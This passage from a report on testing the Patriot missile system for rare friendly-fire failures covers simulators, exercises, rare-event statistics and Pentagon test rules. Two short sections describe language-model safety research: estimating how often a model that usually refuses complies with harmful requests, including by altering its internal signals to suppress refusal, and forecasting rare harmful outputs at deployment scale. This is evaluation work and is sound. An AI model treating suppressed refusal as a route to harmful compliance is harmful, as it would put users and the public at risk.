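These statements establish whose weapons hit the aircraft and that it was a mistake, but not which identification safeguard failed or whether anyone knew beforehand that it might. The case therefore cannot support either account of the Patriot shootdowns. The three jets lost in this one incident also may not be three separate failures, since a single error could have brought down all of them.

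### Known faults in an unmeasured combination

For the Tornado, the evidence supports Hawley's view. Tests had revealed the kind of mistake the computer made, and exercises had shown that IFF often failed. The Army could have narrowed the classification rules or warned the crews without knowing how often the two faults would occur together.

The F/A-18 shootdown better supports the view that testing could not have revealed the failure. If interference between radars was the cause, a test of a single battery would not have shown it. Pre-war tests also probably did not cover the standby procedure, which commanders adopted during the war. But by then there had been some warning of the danger, since Riggs had already seen false missiles appear on the battalion's screens.

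In both cases the Army also had not measured how often crews would catch the computer's mistakes. A programme manager who knew about the misclassification therefore could not tell whether it would lead to the loss of an aircraft every 20,000 flights or every 20 million, and had little evidence for putting a fix ahead of more visible demands such as stopping Scuds. A few dozen staged false alarms could at least have shown whether the crews were a safeguard at all.

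## Can large exercises and hardware simulators bring rare failures out?

After the 2003 shootdowns, the operational test office proposed feeding simulated air traffic into real Patriot equipment and testing batteries during large exercises, among the aircraft of several services and countries. Both methods would expose Patriot to far more friendly aircraft than a missile range could provide, and can reveal faults that occur once in a few thousand encounters. They would probably still miss a one-in-a-million failure unless testers deliberately made the encounters hard, and then the results would not show how often the failure would happen in a war.

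### What the test office recommended

According to DOT&E's *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, its Patriot entry for fiscal 2004, testers had only one flight mission simulator for the initial operational test of the PAC-3 version, so they could test only one battery at a time. Such a test could not have reproduced the F/A-18 shootdown, in which two batteries and a command centre reinforced each other's mistake. DOT&E did not yet have enough data from Iraq for a full evaluation, but the available data suggested a need for one or two more simulators and for testing during joint and coalition exercises.

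A year later, the office formally recommended both ideas in *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*. It wanted testers to load a whole battalion with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, partly to reduce the chance of missing problems. It also wanted red teams, groups that play the enemy, to try to break into Patriot's computer networks during the exercises. It did not suggest using red teams to devise situations in which a crew might fire on a friendly aircraft.

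### How long the recommendations stayed open

The Army still had only one simulator for the 2006 user test. It had acquired a second by fiscal 2007, but the test that was to use both was delayed from 2008 to 2009 and ran from November 2009 to July 2010. According to DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS* for fiscal 2010, this was the first operational test with two synchronised simulators. It gave the battalion headquarters a combined picture from two batteries, but it had no interoperability phase, in which Patriot would have exchanged information with other systems. DOT&E had agreed to a smaller test because the software had changed less than expected.

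The fiscal 2006 edition of *PATRIOT/MEADS CAP* added a request that the simulators model IFF and electronic countermeasures such as jamming. This implies that the simulators could not adequately represent IFF, the safeguard that failed on the Tornado. The request was still open in fiscal 2012, but DOT&E's *Patriot* for fiscal 2013 does not list it among the open recommendations, so the Army had presumably dealt with it by then, ten years after the shootdowns.

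By fiscal 2006 the Army had acted on every recommendation from the previous year except the one to test Patriot in a large exercise with many aircraft types. DOT&E repeated that recommendation for more than a decade, most recently in its fiscal 2017 entry, *PAC-3*. The fiscal 2018 entry, also titled *PAC-3*, has no list of earlier recommendations and does not mention such a test, so the recommendation may have disappeared without anyone carrying it out.

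Defense Secretary William Perry had already asked in 1995, before the shootdowns, for operational tests and training exercises to be conducted together. In 2021 DOT&E said that goal was still just as valid. Progress may have been slow because training takes priority over testing in such exercises, which DOT&E had complained about in 2005.

### What is real in a hardware simulator

In a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, the battery's computers, software and displays are real and the operators can be ordinary soldiers, but the aircraft and missiles are simulated. Testers write a scenario that specifies each object's path, and the simulator feeds the battery the signals those objects would produce. The battery classifies the tracks, and the crew respond as they would in combat. If they fire, the simulator calculates the interceptor's flight.

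Testers know the true identity of every simulated object, so they can count every wrong label, including those the computer corrects before anyone fires. They can also replay the same scenario with one thing changed. For example, a friendly jet might answer the IFF query in one run but not in the next, or testers might run the same traffic through the old software and then the new.

Tests of this kind have found relevant faults. DOT&E's *Patriot* for fiscal 2016 describes ground tests of new software with simulated interceptors and mostly simulated targets. The system did not always detect, classify or discriminate between targets correctly. It also sent too many IFF queries, and its IFF performed worse than in the previous version. The Army changed the software and planned to check the changes in the next operational test. Ground tests of the previous version had found a fault that testing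 a single battery cannot reveal. Batteries sometimes did poorly at combining their bearings to locate a target, according to DOT&E's *Patriot* for fiscal 2012.

Testers found these faults before the new versions entered service, as the office had hoped. But the faults were frequent enough to appear in a single test campaign, and the public entries don't include the error counts needed to calculate a rate.

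Simulator results also depend on how accurate the models are. A test of whether the computer can tell a descending jet from an anti-radiation missile, for example, needs a realistic simulated missile. The office wanted a live flight test against a representative anti-radiation target, partly to validate the models. As of 2006 the Army had not run the test because it had trouble obtaining a target, and the one it had procured through the Navy went to a higher-priority project. By 2016 the Army had deferred the test to 2021, again for lack of a target, so the simulated version of the missile that the Tornado resembled had still not been checked this way.

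Other gaps matter less for fratricide, because testers studying it can stop at the decision to launch. In 2010, for example, the office could not determine how well Patriot would perform against anti-radiation missiles or aircraft because it lacked data on whether the interceptors would destroy them.

Simulation software can produce errors of its own. In the 2016 tests, Patriot's training software sometimes generated spurious alerts and displayed scripted targets wrongly. Testers who see a false missile symbol must find out whether the weapon or the simulation produced it. A simulator can also fail to reproduce a real error, which is harder to notice. Interference between closely spaced radars may have created the false missile of 2003, but a simulator would reproduce that error only if someone had thought to include interference.

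Mixing live and simulated objects would restore some of the missing realism. In the fiscal 2007 edition of *PATRIOT/MEADS CAP*, the office expected the two simulators to present simulated targets to two batteries while real aircraft, some friendly and some playing the enemy, flew overhead. A real transponder could then fail to respond during a simulated missile attack.

### Exercises built around mistaken identity

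The American military already had exercises designed to study identification. In 1995 the All Service Combat Identification Evaluation Team combined joint training with collecting data on identification systems, to assess the equipment rather than grade the operators. Its successor, the Joint Combat Identification Evaluation Team, analysed the participants' displays, radio calls, data links, identification systems and firing decisions to find the causes of fratricide. It also counted missed chances to shoot at enemies, which matters because crews can avoid all fratricide by never firing.

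Small and Gresback's *Team evaluates combat identification* describes an eleven-day exercise with nearly 2,000 participants. The exercise focused on what happens when systems report different positions for the same target, for instance when a radar aircraft's position for an enemy vehicle is a kilometre from a drone's. Analysts recorded almost everything about the event, looked for the root cause of the inconsistent data and sent recommendations to senior commanders.

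This kind of recording can show how a mistake spreads from one unit to the next, and investigators of the F/A-18 shootdown may not have had one. The team's evaluation in 2000 may have been the March field evaluation in which Patriot twice targeted friendly aircraft. If so, an exercise had revealed the danger three years before the war.

The Joint Fires Integration and Interoperability Team later took over this work. Bain reports in *Bold Quest exercise wraps up* that the team took part in Bold Quest, a nine-nation exercise on combat identification in Nevada and California. By 2013 the Joint Staff, which supports the most senior US officers, was leading the Bold Quest exercises, and that year one of them became the main joint test of Mode 5.

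### How the services tested Mode 5 together

The Army, Navy and Air Force developed their Mode 5 equipment separately. In 2006 the test office found that none of them had an adequate plan for testing it. According to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF*, the office asked the Navy to update its test plan before starting production, but the Navy declined and approved initial production. The office took on oversight of Mode 5 that year because it feared that equipment from so many programmes and manufacturers would not work together. An Air Force programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that manufacturers often interpret the same specifications differently.

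Early tests revealed some frequent faults. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5* reports that by 2009 the tests had shown false targets, tracks that swapped places and poor reliability. The Navy completed its own operational test and approved full production in July 2012, before the larger joint test had taken place.

The exercise took place over two weeks in June 2013 off the US East Coast. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF* for fiscal 2013 describes mock friendly and enemy forces with American and allied aircraft that carried equipment from several manufacturers. The aircraft flew air-combat scenarios under the control of an Aegis ship, a radar aircraft or ground controllers, and completed 272 of 294 planned sorties.

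DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* for fiscal 2014 reports the results. Equipment on F-15 and F-16 fighters, a Navy radar aircraft, several helicopters and the Army's Sentinel radar worked together, but Patriot and Aegis both showed deficiencies when they interrogated other aircraft. DOT&E put the details in a classified report and required both systems to return for another joint test.

Some of the problems involved lethal interrogation, the most relevant new feature of Mode 5. This is a final query sent just before firing, which a friendly aircraft's Mode 5 transponder should answer even in standby. Patriot and Aegis both needed to improve their use of it. The feature could save an aircraft whose crew had left a switch in the wrong position, but not one whose transponder had lost power, which is the most likely reason the Tornado did not respond.

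The exercise also revealed problems that an idealized simulation might have missed. The Aegis ship could not join on time because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications over Link 16 because they had not yet received the latest message standard. Analysts had to reconstruct those identifications afterwards, but a Patriot crew with a minute to decide would not have had them.

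The joint test's 272 sorties averaged about 20 a day, while the coalition flew some 1,400 a day in Iraq. In 2004 the office had wanted tests of overload, when too many queries and replies compete at once, but a test with 20 sorties a day provides little evidence about wartime traffic. Even with no wrong identifications, the test would have ruled out only failure rates above about one sortie in 90, by the rule of three.

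The next joint event was not due until fiscal 2017 or 2018, although the Pentagon planned to declare Mode 5 initially operational in 2014. Meanwhile the software kept changing, and the excessive IFF queries of 2016 appeared in a Patriot version written partly to improve Mode 5. In 2024 the crew of the Gettysburg found that their Aegis equipment often failed to show Mode 5, though no public evidence links that fault to the deficiencies of 2013.

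### How many encounters each method buys

An invented example helps compare the two methods. Suppose an exercise has 200 friendly flights a day for ten days and ten Patriot fire units, and every unit observes every flight. That gives 200 × 10 × 10 = 20,000 pairings. Now suppose that two simulators each load one battery with 100 friendly aircraft an hour, around the clock, for a hundred days. That gives 2 × 100 × 24 × 100 = 480,000 pairings. If the pairings are independent, the chances of seeing a failure at least once are as follows:

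| Failure rate per pairing | Exercise (20,000 pairings) | Simulators (480,000 pairings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2% | 38% |

Ruling out the one-in-a-million failure at 95 per cent confidence would take 150 such exercises or more than six such simulator campaigns.

The figures in the simulator column are optimistic because they leave out equipment breakdowns. In developmental tests in 2006, a Patriot battery averaged 7.8 hours between critical failures, and repairs took about as long. At that rate, the hundred days would become nearly two hundred. In the 2012 user test, testers completed only 20 per cent of the planned simulator runs with the newest missile because of breakdowns. Testers also need to vary the scenarios, since replaying one flight path a thousand times gives much less evidence than running a thousand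 different paths.

More importantly, the 38 per cent applies only to failures that the simulation can produce. If a failure depends on radar interference that the simulators don't model, they will never produce it, however long they run. An exercise with real radars close together could produce it, and perhaps has a good chance of doing so if crowding makes the interference common. An exercise revealed the wrong Aegis instructions in the same way, without anyone having to imagine them first.

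### Unbriefed surprises

Testers can learn more from the same number of encounters by choosing harder ones. Hawley quotes an unclassified extract from the Defense Science Board's classified report, which recommended upgrading Patriot's training and simulations so that crews could practise on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". An unbriefed surprise is an event that the crew hasn't been told to expect, such as the data link failing just as a friendly jet with a silent transponder starts to descend.

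The Board was writing about training, but the same scenarios would make better tests. Army investigators had criticised Patriot training for "rote drills", and the Army judged crews by how well they performed those drills. Crews who did well believed they were ready for combat. Hawley argues that automated systems are weakest in unusual situations, so neither the crews nor the computer had faced the situations in which they were most likely to fail.

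Crews are hard to surprise on a test range. During a flight test in 2012, Patriot crews accidentally heard target launches over the range's communications network. The office did not know whether this had affected the result, but it recommended launching targets without notice within longer time windows, and was still recommending this in 2017. In the test that ended in 2010, the crew knew beforehand about a simulated network attack, and the office judged the data on their response biased.

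Hard scenarios reveal more because testers create the confusing situation instead of waiting for it to occur by chance, but they measure only how often crews fire once it has arisen. The wartime rate also depends on how often it arises. Suppose again that crews wrongly fire in one confusing situation out of 20. With that same test result, about two shootdowns would be expected in a war the size of Iraq's if the situation arises on one flight in 1,000, as before, but only about one across 50 such wars if it arises on one flight in 100,000.

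Exercises can supply part of the missing number if analysts log how often transponders stay silent, links fail and jets descend towards batteries during ordinary flying, whether or not a crew come close to firing. In the invented exercise with 2,000 flights, a situation that arises once in 1,000 flights should appear about twice, while one that arises once in 100,000 would probably not appear. Analysts could then use the simulators to measure what crews do in such situations. The resulting estimate would be rough, and it would leave out any dangerous situation that nobody had thought to stage or log.

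## Can computer search find rare failures faster than repeated trials?

A computer can often find a rare failure in far fewer trials than random repetition, because it can steer simulated trials towards danger. But estimating how often a failure would happen is harder than finding it, and some search methods only find failures.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure, which matters most for certification. A single example may be enough for a programmer to repair a fault, but a commander also needs to know how likely the failure is, because a deliberate search can find accidents too improbable to occur in any war. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling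 Proposals* (2024), methods that look for individual failures also tend to converge on one, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave the others unexplored.

### The cost of random simulation

In plain random (Monte Carlo) simulation, the computer draws the conditions of each run at their natural frequencies, then estimates the probability of failure by dividing the number of failures by the number of runs. A count of rare events typically varies by about its square root, so a count of 100 failures varies by about 10, or 10 per cent. If the failure occurs once in a million runs, a tester needs about 100 million runs to reach that accuracy. In general, the relative error after n runs is about 1/√(np), where p is the probability of failure.

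This is over thirty times the three million failure-free trials needed to rule out the same failure rate, because measuring a probability is harder than showing that it lies below a limit. "Within 10 per cent" describes only the typical error, and about one estimate in three would be off by more.

Whether 100 million runs are practical depends on how long each one takes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision, on one set of 75 million simulated encounters (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, *Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018). That was feasible because the aircraft and pilots were software. A Patriot hardware simulator uses real consoles in real time, so if each run took a minute, 100 million would take 190 years.

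### Making the dangerous conditions common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous conditions more frequent in the simulation than in reality, then correcting the result for the difference. Suppose a battery shoots down a friendly jet whenever the jet's transponder is silent and its flight path resembles a missile's. If these conditions are independent and each occurs on one flight in 1,000, both occur on one flight in a million.

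The tester sets the simulator so that each condition occurs in half the runs. Both now occur in a quarter of them. To correct for this, the tester counts each shootdown not as 1 but as its real probability divided by its probability in the simulator:

(0.001 ÷ 0.5) × (0.001 ÷ 0.5) = 4 in a million

About 75 of the 300 runs end in a shootdown. Multiplying 75 by 4 in a million and dividing by 300 gives one in a million, the right answer. The number of shootdowns typically varies by 7.5 either way, or 10 per cent. That is the same precision as 100 million random runs would give. At a minute each, the 300 runs take five hours.

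This case is simple enough to solve without a simulator, by multiplying the two probabilities. The method becomes useful when the outcome is uncertain. If the crew fired in only one in five of these situations, a tester who did not know that rate could measure the overall risk to within 10 per cent in about 1,900 runs, whereas random simulation would need 500 million.

The method needs so few runs because the testers named both conditions in advance. Suppose the simulator also includes radar interference, which by itself causes a shootdown once in 100,000 flights, but the testers don't suspect it and so don't make it more frequent. The true risk is eleven times as high. The 300 runs have only a 0.3 per cent chance of showing an interference shootdown, so the testers would almost certainly report a risk of one in a million, with an apparent error of 10 per cent.

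*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. These models choose their words partly at random, so a model that nearly always refuses a harmful request may occasionally comply. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each request once. After 10,000 answers to each, it had complied at least once with 74 per cent of them.

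Researchers altered a model's internal signals to make refusal less likely, so that they could estimate how often the original model complies with harmful requests from fewer answers. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This works only if the altered model can produce every answer that the original can, which they ensured by mixing some of the original model back in.

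With 1,000 answers per request, most of the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, the method needed a tenth to a twentieth of the usual number of answers. This reduction is much smaller than the factor of 300,000 in the invented shootdown, where the tester knew exactly which conditions to make common. Angell and colleagues had to search for a suitable alteration, and theirs only approximated the ideal one. The comparison with ordinary answers becomes a weak check for harmful answers much rarer than one in 10,000, because 10,000 ordinary answers would usually contain none.

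### Reaching a rare event in stages

Testers can use splitting, or subset simulation, without naming the dangerous conditions, as long as they can score how close each run came to failure. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) explains that engineers adopted the method to study the reliability of structures, but that the idea goes back to older work on rare events in random processes.

Suppose the failure is that Patriot's computer labels a friendly jet as a missile, and the score is how closely the jet's track fits the rules for a missile. A simple version works like this:

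1. Simulate 1,000 flights at random and keep the 100 with the highest scores.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of those 100, rejecting any that score below the lowest of them, until there are 1,000 flights again. The rules for altering them must preserve the natural frequencies of the conditions.
3. Keep the best 100 of the new flights, and repeat until many of the flights end in a wrong label.
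4. Multiply together the fractions that passed each stage.

If one flight in ten passes each of six stages, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the flights within each stage were independent, about 5,400 flights per stage would reduce the error to 10 per cent. Those 32,400 flights would take about three weeks at a minute each. Real applications need more, because copies of the same flight resemble each other.

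*Adaptive multilevel subset simulation with selective refinement* (Elfverson, Scheichl and Weissmann, 2022) describes the failure probability as a product of conditional probabilities. Each stage measures the risk among runs that have already come close to failure. Splitting therefore avoids the error of measuring steps separately and assuming they are independent. If a lost data link makes several steps more likely at once, runs with a lost link will be common among those kept for later stages, and those stages will measure the risk under that condition.

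However, splitting works well only if the score rises as a flight gets closer to the failure. Radar interference might suddenly create a false missile track, in which case the flights about to suffer it would score no higher than the rest, and splitting would have little advantage over random simulation. A misleading score could make splitting worse than random simulation. If testers kept only the steepest descents when the fault affected shallow ones, the algorithm would discard the flights they were looking for.

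### Searching for the likeliest accident

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee and colleagues developed it partly to test prototypes of ACAS X while the US aviation regulator was still designing the system. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The researchers looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

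The search program plays the environment against the system. In these experiments it controlled how the pilots manoeuvred when they were not following an instruction from ACAS X. It received points as follows:

- At each step, it received the logarithm of the probability of the manoeuvre it had chosen. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a likelier sequence earned a higher total.
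- If the encounter ended in a near collision, it received a bonus.
- If not, it lost points in proportion to how far apart the aircraft had stayed, so a close miss scored better than a wide one.

The program found high-scoring sequences by tree search, a technique also used in game-playing software. It began with a few random manoeuvres and simulated each encounter to the end. It returned more often to the opening manoeuvres that had scored well and extended them, while still trying some it had explored less. It needed no access to the internal workings of ACAS X, which the researchers had received only as a finished program. It chose the number that determined each random draw in the simulator, so it could replay any sequence exactly and continue from there.

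The program searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated attempts at each, and found near collisions in 18. In 100 encounters among three aircraft, it found them in 25. Random simulation, given the same computing time as tree search, found no near collisions in two-aircraft encounters.

The three-aircraft searches exposed a fault in coordination. ACAS X units exchange messages in pairs to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. In rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and the system directed them all to fly at the same vertical rate, so they drew closer horizontally without separating in height. The developers already knew about this problem, but finding it again is still encouraging because the failure, like the F/A-18 shootdown, arose from the interaction of several units.

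An extension of the method compares two systems by looking for encounters in which one fails and the other does not. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 sequences in which ACAS X allowed a near collision that its predecessor, TCAS, prevented. It found 39 with the roles reversed. Each time the Army changed Patriot's software, it could use such a comparison to look for friendly aircraft that the old version would have spared and the new one would shoot down.

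None of these counts is an accident rate. The 18 per cent describes encounters that started in positions likely to lead to a near collision and that an opponent then made as difficult as possible. A search that finds nothing does not prove safety either, because in the other 82 encounters Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the program had missed one. Their model was also simplified, with noise-free sensors, pilots who obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay, and none of the early traffic alerts that make sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft less likely.

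Patriot would be harder to search this way, because a shootdown depends on what the crew does. The two-aircraft searches took 200,000 simulated attempts. At a minute per attempt, a real crew would need 139 days without a break, and would soon learn to distrust every missile symbol. A search would therefore need a software model of the crew, but the Army had never measured how often its crews caught the computer's mistakes.

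### Covering every combination of a few conditions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based its approach to combinatorial testing on a pattern in past software failures, most of which took only one or two conditions to trigger. In one NASA database application, 67 per cent of failures needed only one input value to trigger them, 93 per cent needed no more than two, and 98 per cent needed no more than three. NIST (2016) reported that neither it nor other researchers had found a failure that involved more than six conditions.

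Testers can use this pattern by covering every combination of a few conditions at a time, rather than every combination of all of them. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) give the example of a panel with 34 on/off switches. The panel has 17 billion possible settings, but 33 tests can cover every setting of every group of three switches. So few are needed because each test covers one setting of each of the 5,984 groups of three. Covering every setting of every group of four takes 85 tests.

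To build such a set, testers list the conditions that might matter, choose a few values for each and decide how many conditions to combine. Software then generates a compact list of tests, called a covering array. The list grows quickly as the combinations get larger. For 20 conditions with five values each, it takes 444 tests to cover every group of three and 3,019 to cover every group of four. Adding conditions has a smaller effect. With 30 conditions instead of 20, covering every group of four takes 3,749 tests.

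In the method's best-known trial, described in *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software*, Kuhn and Okun tested a TCAS module with 12 inputs, using 41 faulty versions prepared by other researchers. Many of the faults were small slips, such as a "greater than" sign in place of "greater than or equal to". Covering all pairs of inputs exposed 53 per cent of the faults, and covering all groups of up to five exposed all of them, according to *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2008 article by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker. Covering groups of up to six took 17,000 tests, less than 4 per cent of the 460,800 possible combinations.

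Those 17,000 tests took only a few minutes, so the team could probably have run every combination in a few hours. The result is more useful as evidence about larger programs, which cannot be tested completely, but that evidence is limited because the module was small and the faults were planted. The six-condition limit is also based on failures that somebody had discovered, and failures that need seven or eight conditions would be the hardest to discover. NIST says there is no guarantee of finding every defect.

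For Patriot, the conditions could include a silent transponder, a lost data link, missing IFF codes, a descending jet and a second battery nearby. If testers listed 34 yes-or-no conditions, a covering array of 33 tests would include every combination of three. It would therefore include a combination of three faults that each occur on one flight in ten, which twenty random test flights would probably miss.

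Testers usually have trouble working out the correct output for thousands of unusual inputs, but for fratricide this is easier because they know which simulated aircraft are friendly. However, speed, height and angle vary continuously, so testers have to pick a few values of each and would miss any fault confined to a narrow range between two of them. Covering arrays best suit software that responds the same way every time. If a crew wrongly fires one time in 20 in a particular confusing situation, a single test of that situation will probably end safely. A covering array also gives no estimate of how often the dangerous combination would arise in a war.

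### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Developers of language models also have to judge a large deployment from a small test, perhaps a thousand questions for a model that users will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst response in deployment from the pattern of responses in the test.

They measured the probability that each test question would elicit a harmful answer from the model, even if it had not given one. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten points and extended it to estimate how high the worst question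 would score among many more questions.

They made forecasts for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. When they used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the probability of failure on the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. For forecasts of misuse from 900 questions to 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent. Some misses were very large, since the average error in the first set, on a logarithmic scale, was about a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time.

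A weapon tester could likewise record how close each trial came to failure, for example by logging how long the system labeled a jet as a missile, even if nobody fired. But Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets of questions from the same source and did not study what happens when the questions change, as a battery's conditions change between a test range and a war.

### What the simulator leaves out

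Even an accurate search depends on the frequencies that testers put into the simulator. Suppose the tester in the importance-sampling example assumed that transponders fail to answer on one flight in 1,000, but in wartime they fail on one in ten. The estimate of one in a million would then be a hundred times too low, although its calculated error would still be only 10 per cent.

If testers learn the true frequency, perhaps from logs of a large exercise, they can correct that mistake without repeating the 300 runs. They only have to change the weight on each shootdown from 4 in a million to 4 in 10,000, which raises the estimate to one in 10,000.

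They cannot correct for a missing mechanism in the same way. The ACAS X simulator had noiseless sensors, so no search in it could have found a near collision caused by sensor noise. A covering array combines only the conditions that someone listed. In a Patriot simulator without radar interference, the probability of a shootdown caused by interference would be zero, whichever search method was used.

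## What do the Board's later studies and today's test rules require?

In two later studies, the Defense Science Board accepted that some military systems will enter service before anyone has tested everything they might do. It asked the Pentagon for much larger simulations before that point, and for ways to detect and contain failures afterwards. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for extensive testing but, as the Board described it, set no numerical limit on how often failures could occur. Two analysts who studied the Patriot shootdowns disagree about what should protect friendly forces where testing falls short.

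### Why the Board gave up on testing everything

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) dealt mostly with drones and other unmanned vehicles that make some of their own decisions. Testers usually repeated a scripted event, measured the response and compared it with a specification. The task force thought this would not work for a machine that can reach its goal in several ways, because testers may not be able to write down the right response in advance. The task force wanted testers to predict the machine's decisions with a model that also gave the uncertainty of each prediction. Its example was Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and gave a confidence level with each answer.

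Safety rules at test ranges also limit testing. Staff confine an unmanned vehicle to a planned path and often abort the test if it strays, in many cases wrecking the vehicle. Some ranges had relaxed these limits for long-range missiles based on the calculated risk to people nearby, but that calculation requires a good model of how the system can fail. Testers therefore need to understand how a vehicle can fail before safety staff will allow the freer movement that would reveal those failures.

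Four years later, the Defense Science Board (2016) gave two reasons why testing can never be complete. A system may face more possible inputs than conventional tests can cover, and software that learns from experience "cannot be exhaustively tested" because its behavior may change over time. Only the first reason applies to the Patriot of 2003, which compared tracks with stored rules.

To address that problem, the Board proposed simulating thousands of random but realistic cases, measuring the results statistically, and then running live tests of the extreme cases to check that the model matched the real system. Thousands of simulated runs would be a great improvement on five flight tests a year, but still too few for a failure as rare as a Patriot shootdown. By the rule of three, 10,000 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 3,300. Even if a simulator had exactly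 reproduced the 2003 rate of one shootdown per 20,500 flights, 10,000 random flights would have had only a 39 per cent chance of including a shootdown.

The Board also warned that models go out of date. In some programmes, engineers build a model early to compare designs and then do not update it as the design changes. A tester who searched such a model for rare failures would be examining an outdated design. The Board wanted the Pentagon to have full access to the models and data, and to keep the models accurate for as long as the weapon was in use.

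### Finding failures and living with them

None of the Board's 2005 remedies for Patriot was a test method. Repairing Mode 4, sharing information, giving operators more control and setting up safe return corridors would all have made a shootdown less likely, even if no test had produced one. The later studies cover finding failures in much more detail, partly because they had a different purpose. The 2005 task force wanted to give people more control over one highly automated weapon, whereas the later groups wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy and saw a lack of trust as an obstacle.

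Besides simulation, the 2016 study recommended red teams, which it defined as independent groups that challenge a system with an adversary's mindset, at every stage from concept to training. No adversary caused the Patriot shootdowns, so a team that thought only about enemy attacks might never have considered a friendly jet with a failed transponder. The Board also called for research on testing groups of machines that influence one another. It was thinking of swarms of autonomous devices, but batteries that interfere with each other's radars pose a similar problem.

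The Board also made proposals for dealing with failures that reach the field. In 2012 it asked for a shared channel through which operators in all the services could report how autonomous systems behaved in training and on missions. Such a channel could have helped Patriot crews in Iraq, because crews at sites in different parts of the theatre did not tell each other about anomalies. In 2016 the Board said that designers should build systems that can detect when they are operating outside the conditions they were designed for and alert their operators.

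It also described two devices that could help while a system is running. One is a simulator inside the machine that tries out each incoming command and checks the result against a set of rules before the machine carries it out. In the F/A-18 case, such a preview might have shown the battalion's tactical director that ordering the launchers to "ready" would launch missiles. It would probably not have saved the Tornado, because a simulator that used the same wrong label would have predicted a successful shot at an anti-radiation missile.

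The other device is a second processor that runs beside the main one, as on the Navy's Aegis system. It lets operators see what a new function would do before anyone connects it to the weapon, and it can record data for later analysis. If the Army tried out new classification rules this way, every friendly aircraft within view would test them without risking a launch. If the processor labelled no aircraft as a missile during an air campaign of 41,000 flights, analysts could rule out mislabelling rates above about one flight in 14,000. They would need to know afterwards what each aircraft was, and they would need working recorders, which the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 reportedly did not have.

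The Board wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, with repeated cycles of building, testing and changing it. It complained that the Pentagon's strong separation of developmental from operational testing conflicts with the best ways to develop software that learns. Ding and Hawley make a similar complaint about the waterfall sequence. But the separation is meant to keep developers from judging their own work. Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to support the release of Patriot software in 2006, and testers who worked alongside the developers every day might find such pressure harder to resist.

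The Board suggested trying these methods first on logistics software. Experts can judge a delivery plan quickly, and users can go back to the previous version of the software if a new one works poorly. An air-defence unit can also go back to older software, but doing so cannot undo a mistaken shootdown.

Congress later ordered a broader study of Pentagon testing, in which the Defense Science Board (2024) had to compare military with commercial practice and advise on the offices that oversee testing. The task force described testing in its covering memorandum as part of an engineering process that should give "sufficient confidence" to operate in complex environments. That phrase alone does not specify how many trials to run. Continuous testing would need staff, and the 2025 cuts have left the operational test office with more work than it can handle.

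### What the Pentagon's rules ask for

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012, governs autonomy in weapons. According to the Defense Science Board, it subjects lethal autonomous weapons to a much more rigorous review and approval process but does not ban them. The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses and authorises each target. A human-supervised weapon engages targets itself, but a person can usually step in and stop it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. Patriot's semi-automatic mode resembles the first kind and its automatic mode the second, so ordering a crew to switch modes can move a battery from one category to the other.

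The directive's stated aim is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, a term that covers fratricide. It requires extensive verification, validation, testing and evaluation before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon. It also recommends automated regression testing, in which a computer reruns old tests after each software change to check that nothing has broken. This can catch a new version of Patriot that handles IFF worse than the last one, as happened in 2016, but rerunning 5,000 old cases gives little evidence about a fault that appears once in a million new ones.

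The word "minimize" sets no specific target. In its account of the directive, the Board mentions no maximum failure rate, no minimum number of trials and no duty to monitor a weapon after fielding. The law on operational testing does not set a target either, because the service that buys the weapon supplies the criteria. A service could therefore meet a general duty to test thoroughly with a few dozen engagements, which would be enough to rule out a failure rate of one in every ten or twenty attempts, but not a lower one.

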